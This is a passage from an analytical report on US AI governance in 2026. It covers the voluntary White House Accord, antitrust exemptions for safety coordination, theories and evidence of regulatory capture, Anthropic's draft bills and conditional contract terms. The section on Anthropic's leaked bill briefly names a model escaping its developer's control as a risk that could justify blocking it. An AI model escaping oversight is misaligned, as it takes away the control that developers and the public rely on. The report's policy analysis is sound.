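None of the layers requires a company to hold back a model that does badly. The companies promise to fix problems, but the Accord sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to fix them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. For example, a firm could help design a developer's controls, then agree to a narrow review and approve them. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would probably gain from stricter rules, but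 the Accord does leave these terms undefined.

The Accord has a supervisor of sorts. By early October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the dates in the table. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of it.)

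None of those dates had arrived by 6 December, so the meeting had produced a timetable and little that outsiders could check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

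### What the companies received

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump publicly repeated his support for building data centres quickly, despite local opposition and an election five weeks away. The companies badly want to build quickly, but his support was not new. His July 2025 order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, had already made easing federal rules on data centres a priority and promised the use of federal land.

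In December 2025, before the Accord, Trump had also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Relief from state law is valuable to a developer that would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states, and only the federal government can provide it nationwide.

No public evidence links either favour to the safety promises. Both policies were in place months before the Accord, and both help companies that did not sign it. Microsoft, for example, can still use the federal land policy, and a signatory would keep access to it even if it never hired an auditor.

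The bipartisan House draft comes closer to an explicit exchange, because it pairs a freeze on state AI laws with mandatory audits of four developers. Three of them signed the Accord themselves, and Google signed for the fourth, its subsidiary Google DeepMind. But the freeze would protect even a developer that broke the audit rules.

The companies may have hoped the Accord would help them avoid stricter regulation. If it delayed a law letting Washington block unsafe models, it could be worth far more to them than an audit would cost. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the recent safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". But no official is known to have promised to oppose legislation in return for signatures, and the Accord says that turning its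 commitments into law may later make sense.

Money is another possible but unproven motive. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. The donation may have helped OpenAI get a hearing, but that doesn't show it affected the Accord's terms.

Companies could have signed out of fear as much as for favours. Four days before Amodei signed, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A company in that position has good reason to accept an invitation from the president, whatever the document says.

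An unstated penalty is a poor way to secure safety, even if one exists. A developer can't estimate what it would lose by breaking its promise, which is L in the compliance condition p × L ≥ C. It may lose nothing, or officials may retaliate through a contract or an export licence. It also can't tell which conduct would bring the penalty. Officials can use an unwritten threat against a company that criticises the president as easily as against one that skips an audit.

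### An exemption from antitrust law

Antitrust law makes it risky for rival developers to slow down together. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a court might treat a pact to delay new models as such an agreement. Permission to make the pact would be a privilege that only the government could grant, and it would need no public money. This permission would be most useful when danger is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two developers would both rather go slowly but each needs to know that the other will.

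Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work does not have to wait for one. Each has a point, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a method for testing models is unlikely to harm customers. Agreeing to postpone releases is much riskier, and it is also the kind of promise a developer would least like to make alone.

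On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim may fail, because courts usually require more than similar public statements before they infer an agreement. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any private meeting on the subject.

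Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Officials can issue guidance quickly and revise it, and it gives companies less cover than an exemption would to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals in the name of safety.

But guidance mainly covers when the agencies themselves will sue. It would not have stopped the subscribers, who brought a private case. A company worried about customers' lawsuits would need Congress to change the law, and Congress could limit the change to particular safety agreements.

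The Accord makes this problem more pressing without solving it. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the six companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature does not protect those meetings from antitrust law.

An exemption is limited as a bargaining tool because it is valuable to a developer that already wants to coordinate on safety but worth almost nothing to one that wants to race. The government could use it to make cautious companies bolder in working together, but would need something else to persuade a reluctant company to join them.

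### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The Accord's defenders can point first to how quickly it was reached. Six competitors, including some that disagree sharply about the dangers of AI, accepted the same four commitments while Congress was still negotiating. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a start" and something the whole industry could accept. Amodei, who wants much stronger rules, also called it a start.

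They can also argue that it prepares the way for a law. Once companies have audit teams and board committees, lawmakers can require them without making anyone build a new system. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done.

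Critics reply that nobody can enforce the Accord and any company can drop it. Clayton's task force can call meetings and publish dates, but the Accord gives it nothing to withhold from a company that misses them. Consumer-protection law might be a weak substitute, because a company that advertises audits it never had could face a claim for deceiving customers. That would not help if the company openly dropped its commitment.

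The record of earlier promises supports both sides. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

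These companies published their policies, but the policies committed them to little. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some companies also appeared to weaken their commitments in later versions without a clear reason, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether such changes were justified.

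Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. Even so, a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

Judging by these results, the Accord addresses a real weakness. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. If all six signatories set up a competent internal team and a board committee that reads its reports, several will probably have better oversight than their policies required in 2025.

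The Seoul policies also show how a voluntary promise can gain legal force. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The maximum fine is small, since Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but the Accord has no penalty at all. If a federal freeze on state AI laws covered SB 53, it could remove the fine and leave developers freer to break the safety promises they had already made.

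## How these exchanges turn into capture

A developer that finds a safety obligation expensive can break it or persuade officials to weaken it. Persuasion is safer for the company, because nobody can punish it for obeying the weakened rule. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of influence for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as transport, defence and medicine.

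### Theories and a test

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He thought firms wanted four things from the state: money, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Established firms often prefer limits on new competitors to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to set lower limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from lorries.

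Stigler's theory does not explain why governments sometimes act against a powerful industry. In 1980 Congress opened American trucking to new competitors even though established trucking companies and their union fought the change. Moss and Carpenter argue that capture comes in degrees, and that the evidence no longer supports the old view that powerful firms inevitably capture their regulators.

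Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained in 1991 how a firm can capture an agency that knows something the legislature does not. In their model, the agency may find evidence that would lead the legislature to treat the firm less generously. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide it, and the firm would gladly pay for its silence. The payment need not be a bribe, and could be a job later on. To keep the agency honest, the legislature has to reward it for reporting by at least

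s = R ÷ (1 + λ)

R is the value of silence to the firm, and λ is the amount the firm wastes for each $1 of benefit it passes to officials, so giving them $1 costs it $(1 + λ). Suppose hiding a test result would save an AI developer $200 million by avoiding a delay, and the developer has to spend $100 for every $1 of benefit that reaches an official. The reward for reporting would still have to be $2 million, far more than any government pays its testers. Most officials are honest without such a reward, but the temptation is strong when so much money depends on one finding.

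Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what someone must show to prove capture:

1. A definition of the public interest that evidence could overturn.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where the rules still help but less than they should.

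People disagree most about how to define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the laws Congress has passed and asking whether policy has moved away from them towards what the industry wants. This works for medicines, which the law requires to be safe and effective, but it is harder for frontier AI because Congress has not yet passed a law specifying how safe a model must be.

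### Reliance on one supplier

When a government gives most of its work to one firm, that firm gains experience, cleared staff and knowledge of the government's systems. Its rivals win less work, and some leave the market. Officials then find it harder to punish the firm, which can ask for easier terms when its contract is renewed.

American defence contracting has moved far in this direction. The Defense Department reported in 2022 that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal with it directly, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five, and the number of companies making tactical missiles from 13 to three. The department had encouraged the mergers. At a dinner in 1993, its deputy secretary, William Perry, warned executives that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies.

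Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan (2020) found that this consolidation led the department to award more contracts without competition, and to use more contracts that repay a supplier's costs and fewer with a fixed price. But large weapons did not become significantly more expensive, probably because the government is often the only buyer and can bargain hard. The government has less control over the prices of small parts that only one company makes. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from the supplier TransDigm and judged the profit excessive on 46.

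This is good evidence of dependence, which weakens any threat to withdraw a contract. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the department wanted the mergers in order to save money.

The AI industry could become similarly concentrated. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) writes that the largest technology companies control much of the computing power, data and product distribution that a new developer needs. He warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few companies sell nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. The Pentagon had three other suppliers when it excluded Anthropic, so it has not reached that point.

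### Reliance on the firm's information

An agency that regulates a new technology usually has to ask the companies how it works. The companies choose which tests to describe and which problems to stress. Officials who have no other source of information may write rules that reflect the companies' view, even if everyone involved is honest.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), calls a related tactic "information capture". Companies send an agency so much technical material that only other companies have the resources to follow the argument. In 2011 she and two colleagues examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups had. Officials therefore heard mostly from industry while they were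 making their early choices, though this does not show that the rules were bad, because a factory's engineers often know things that officials need.

AI has the features that make this problem worse. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, a large gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and a concentration of resources in a few companies. An understaffed agency can lose control of a test even when the law requires one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline, so delays at the agency would make its tests matter less.

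China's national team went further, because its companies helped write and apply the rules. DigiChina describes them as the "de facto architects" of their industries' standards. Alibaba also had to ensure that its partners in city-management projects obeyed the law on public infrastructure and information systems. A company with that job learns more than the ministry does about how the rules work in practice. But the same standards could also help competitors, since products that work together make it harder for one company to dominate.

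### Movement of staff

An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently. Former officials can also use their old contacts to get their new employer heard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found in 2008 that 52 defence contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials from the Defense Department. Seven of the contractors employed about 65% of them. At least 422 might have been working on contracts connected with their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen. In 2021 the GAO reported that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 such former officials in 2019.

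Research on how these moves affect officials' decisions is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. An AI tester could similarly impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw in its model, though probably not by trying to stop the model's release.

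AI developers have recruited from the governments they deal with. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, within a year of the institute's testing agreement with the company. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that autumn. OpenAI then hired George Osborne, a former chancellor. In the other direction, the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as reserve officers in June 2025 to advise it on technology.

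None of these appointments shows that an official did a company a favour, and banning them could leave governments without anyone who understands the models. But there are so few frontier developers that an expert tester who wants to stay in the field will probably see most of them as possible employers.

### Who pays the regulator

American drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their products since 1992. In the early 2020s the fees supplied nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spent on regulating human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, but the industry gains influence because the FDA negotiates with it every five years over what the fees will pay for. If Congress failed to renew the fees, the agency would have to dismiss many of its reviewers.

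The industry mainly wanted faster reviews, and it got them. The median review time for an ordinary new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the GAO. For the first ten years, the law let the FDA spend the fees on reviewing new drugs, the task companies cared about most, but not on monitoring whether drugs already on sale were harming people.

Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that officials rushed some decisions, although FDA staff disputed the data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost them at most 56,000 through unsafe drugs. If their estimate is roughly right, the fees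 served patients as well as companies, and an agency can depend on an industry's money without policy shifting against the public.

The link between payment and leniency is clearer when a company hires its own inspector. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported more truthfully. The White House Accord leaves each AI company to hire its own auditor, much as those factories did.

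### Rules that only large firms can afford

Some safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. If outside evaluations cost $5 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would spend half its revenue on them. Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of what it took in during the first nine months of 2026. A large developer might support an expensive rule because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

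Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied how Europe's data-protection law affected websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Use of these suppliers fell by 15% soon after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. But large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law, and the evidence doesn't show that they designed it to keep competitors out. A rule that favours big companies by accident fails the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

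Governments can also write conditions that help newcomers. In 1956 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its more than 7,800 existing patents free of charge. Corrigan cites research that found follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose 15%, with small and medium-sized companies producing a significant share of the new patents.

### Evidence from AI policy

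The most direct research on capture in American AI policy comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts and recorded which channels of industry influence each one mentioned.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems policymakers discuss |
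| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials and the public learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Gaining deference through prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. They focused less on rules that shut out small companies, which were Stigler's main concern. The study records what informed people believed, which helps show where to look for capture, but it does not measure how far companies changed any policy. Its sample of 17 people is also too small to show which channel matters most.

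Company spending has grown since then. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million the year before. Meta, a much older company with many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. More money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

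These sums make influence plausible, but the donors wanted different things. Carpenter and Moss's definition refers to the interests of "the regulated industry", and AI developers don't have a single interest. If Congress passed a strict law, one company might have captured it at the expense of the others, or the law's supporters might have persuaded Congress on its merits.

California's SB 53 comes closer to meeting the test. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill and gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. This case has a stated public purpose, a visible change in the text and known lobbying by companies. It is still hard to prove that the lobbying caused the change, because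 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, which gave the sponsor his own reasons to compromise.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' control over regulation and public debate as a growing threat to the rule of law. It covers governments' complicity as well as industry interference.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's accusation

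On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

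David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell one family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

Whether he is right depends heavily on which companies the law would cover. In June, Anthropic published a framework that covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and had either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, thinks only about five companies currently meet both conditions. In October, Sacks said some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that its draft bill would eventually cover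 most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes this as a dispute over the computing threshold.

Sacks would have a good point about a law that used that threshold alone. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about seven million chip-hours on chips like Isambard-AI's, which costs roughly $17 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price is falling. The revenue and spending conditions would protect most of them, so his objection is much weaker if the law keeps those conditions and raises the computing threshold over time.

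Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge by saying that the company tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier developers, including itself, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit would reduce the leader's sales but could also help preserve its lead.

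Safety advocates have accused Anthropic of almost the opposite offence. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court.

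Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. The draft set no standards for outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. It would have required courts to consider any harm to a developer from blocking its model, but not the harm from leaving the model on the market. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the rival bill on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

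The draft was weaker than Anthropic's own earlier proposals. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June framework proposed evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning them so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Under the leaked draft, a laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. Amodei argues in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

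So far, the evidence fairly clearly falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Anthropic has written a bill and lobbied for it, but policy has not shifted. Congress had passed no new law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the new proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks's claim of capture is therefore still a prediction.

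A few kinds of evidence could settle the matter if Congress does pass a law:

- Successive drafts, with records of who asked for each change, would show whether Anthropic had fought for the clauses that bind it or had quietly traded them away.
- Compliance costs by size of company would test the claim about start-ups. So would the number of new developers entering the market, compared with the years before.
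- Enforcement records would show whether the government ever delayed an Anthropic model, and whether it treated rivals in the same position alike.

Sacks's interests deserve the same scrutiny, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups that would rather not pay for evaluations. The LessWrong post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes how an industry can use the charge of capture to argue against regulation it dislikes. Sacks would instead rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm has occurred (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei also wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough on its own. They disagree over whether the government should be able to act before anyone has been hurt, and the size of Anthropic's profits doesn't settle that question.

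### When officials capture the firm

Officials can also exploit companies, using a contract or licence to make them give money, praise or political support. The economist Fred McChesney called this "rent extraction" in 1987. In his account, a politician threatens to impose a cost on a firm, and the firm pays to avoid it. The public may never see a new rule, because the firm has already paid.

American chip policy has come close to this. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. Officials had justified the controls as protecting national security, which a share of the revenue does nothing to improve. That same month Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and about two weeks later the company agreed to give the government a stake of roughly 10%, which did not make anyone safer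 either. Both payments were for the Treasury, so they were not bribes.

Capture and extraction can look alike from outside. Brockman's $25 million donation to a committee aligned with Trump might have been an attempt to buy influence or to gain protection from an administration that punishes its critics. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who made the first move and whether the demand served the purpose for which the law grants the power. If officials punish a critic for conduct that they tolerate in a friendly rival, they are probably rewarding loyalty.

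Judge Lin's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic is the best evidence of this failure in AI so far, because she could examine officials' emails and memoranda. However, the D.C. Circuit viewed the Pentagon's reasons more favourably.

Political attacks on a developer can lead to regulatory capture. Hashim thinks the leaked bill reads like the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government attacked it. A developer that fears political punishment will ask for laws that make it hard for officials to block a model. Those laws would also hinder an honest regulator who had found a real danger.

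In the four main cases, the evidence that governments and firms depended on each other is much better than the evidence that this dependence turned policy against the public.

| Case | Who depended on whom | Route with the best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national team | The science ministry relied on members to build platforms and shape standards. Members relied on the state for access to public systems | Information, through the companies' role in setting standards | Weak. Their role is clear, but nobody has shown that it weakened safety rules |
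| US defence contracts | The Pentagon relies on five large prime contractors, but it had several AI suppliers. Anthropic's other customers made it vulnerable to a blacklist | Reliance on few suppliers and movement of staff. The Anthropic dispute points to pressure by officials | Strong for consolidation and staff movement, mixed for their effects. One court found retaliation against Anthropic |
| British compute and land | The government relied on developers for investment and voluntary access to models. Small users relied on free computing time | Movement of staff, in a few prominent cases | Weak. The government had little leverage, which explains its light terms without any capture |
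| US drug licensing | The FDA relied on companies for fees and trial data. Companies relied on it for access to the market | Funding by industry | Strong that fees changed the agency's priorities, mixed on whether patients lost by it |

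## Terms that keep a privilege conditional

Even without regulatory capture, a government can lose leverage over a developer by delivering what it promised, because it can't threaten to withhold something the developer already has. How quickly this happens and what the government can do about it depend on the terms of the deal.

### How leverage runs out

Suppose a government lends a developer 10,000 chips for a year in return for a promise to run a safety test. At $2 an hour per chip, the loan is worth about $175 million, which the developer receives in equal quarterly installments. Postponing the test would save the developer $20 million, but the government would have a 30% chance of catching the breach, and would then stop all further deliveries.

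| Quarters already delivered | Value still to come | Expected loss from a breach | Does it pay to run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $175 million | $53 million | Yes |
| One | $131 million | $39 million | Yes |
| Two | $88 million | $26 million | Yes |
| Three | $44 million | $13 million | No |
| Four | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Better inspection would help until the last delivery, though with one quarter left the government would have to catch 46% of breaches to make the test worthwhile. After the last delivery, even perfect inspection would not help.

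Some privileges deliver their benefits faster than others. A developer gets nearly all the benefit of a public dataset on the day it copies the data, while a developer with a monthly electricity discount still has future discounts to lose.

### Bonds and clawbacks

A bond is a sum that the developer deposits with a third party at the start and forfeits if it breaks a term. In the example, a bond of $23 million would be enough to restore the incentive in the last quarter. After the last delivery, the bond would have to be $67 million, because 30% of $67 million is $20 million. A rich developer could pay a bank to guarantee that sum, which would cost about $1.3 million a year at a 2% fee. A start-up might not find a willing bank, so the government could instead hold back most of its chip time until it had run the test.

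A clawback leaves the money with the developer until officials detect a breach and demand repayment. Nobody can return used chip time, so the developer would have to repay its value in cash. If it owed the full $175 million, its expected loss would stay at about $53 million throughout the year and afterwards. But officials have to pursue the debt, perhaps for years in court. If the developer expects them to pursue only one in three detected breaches, its expected loss after the last delivery falls to $17.5 million, and it skips the test.

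A bond is safer for the government because the developer is the one that has to sue. Either device must last as long as the duty it supports. For example, a bond that ends with the chip loan does nothing to make a developer protect the resulting model's weights for the next three years.

### The rest of the deal

The simplest protection is to make the developer meet its obligations before it receives the privilege. *Industrial policy with conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2026), a study of nine subsidy schemes, distinguishes conditions that a firm meets to qualify for a benefit from conditions it has to meet afterwards. A failure to meet the first kind is almost certain to be detected, because a firm that can't show proof gets nothing. Requiring proof first would have prevented the late confirmatory trials that followed early drug approvals. This approach suits a security upgrade or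 a test of an existing model. It can't cover incident reports or models that the developer has yet to train, so the government should make each later delivery of the privilege conditional on the developer meeting the duties due before then.

Open eligibility, in which any company that meets published criteria can apply, protects against the favouritism that critics suspected in the FDA's priority vouchers. The criteria work best when officials can measure them. Mazzucato and Rodrik note that South Korea and Taiwan tied cheap credit and tax breaks to explicit export targets in the 1960s. Exports are easy to count, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's safety. Some privileges, such as a place in the queue for a grid connection, are too scarce to give to everyone who qualifies, so officials have to rank the applicants. They should publish the ranking and the reasons for it.

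A government with several suppliers loses less when it drops one of them. The others need security clearances and working software to take over, and maintaining these costs money. Competition can also work against safety, as it did when the Pentagon could turn to developers with fewer objections than Anthropic. Every supplier's contract should therefore contain the same safety terms.

Published contracts make it more embarrassing for officials to overlook a breach. A government could publish the duties, the deadlines and whether the developer met them, while keeping the details of security measures secret.

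Officials are reluctant to cancel a contract over a late report, so if cancellation is the only penalty, a late report will often go unpunished. In the example, a $67 million fine deters a missed test as well as cancellation does at any stage. A contract could suspend chip time for a week after a late report, take part of the bond for a missed test, and end the deal only for deliberate deception. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power. A short rehearsed suspension early on would show whether officials can switch off a developer's access.

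Expiry and rebidding stop a firm from becoming permanently favoured, and they give the government more leverage near the end of a term, when it has the least. Suppose the developer in the example has an even chance of winning another year of chips, but would lose that chance if caught skipping the test. Its expected loss from skipping the test with one quarter left rises from $13 million to $39 million. The threat works only if the government would really give the chips to another firm. Short terms also suit chip time better than land, since nobody will build a data centre on a one-year lease. For land, the government could instead grant a long lease that lets it revise the safety terms every two years.

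One agreement can't carry all of this, though. Mazzucato and Rodrik warn that a long shopping list of conditions can stifle innovation.

### Separating promotion from policing

An agency that has to make an industry grow will find it awkward to punish the companies in it. The best-known attempt to solve this problem comes from nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the Atomic Energy Commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs.

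On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. Both opened in January 1975.

The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. The staff had a new employer, but their main work was still licensing reactors. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. One NRC commissioner described the agency as "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

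A president can also push the two jobs back together. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC is rewriting its rules under an executive order that directs it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supports more efficient rules but questions whether the NRC has examined how its 27 rulemakings, which affect 47 regulations, would together affect safety and independent oversight. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defends the agency's autonomy and says that soaring demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster.

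The US Commerce Department houses CAISI, which tests frontier AI models, but it also subsidises chip factories, decides on chip exports and holds shares in Intel. A separate testing body would have fewer reasons to go easy on a developer, though it would still need to stay close to the industry. Mazzucato and Rodrik draw on the sociologist Peter Evans, who thought officials needed both close contact with firms, to learn what to ask for, and enough independence to insist on it.

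### The CHIPS Act under two administrations

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build semiconductor factories in the United States. The programme used many of the terms described above, though for purposes unrelated to AI safety, and it has already passed to an administration with different aims.

The Commerce Department generally pays a company only after proof that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of date in the agreements:

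- If a company misses the anticipated date, it loses nothing.
- If it misses the due date, it loses the payment for that milestone.
- If it has not finished the whole project by the clawback date, the department may demand back what it has paid.

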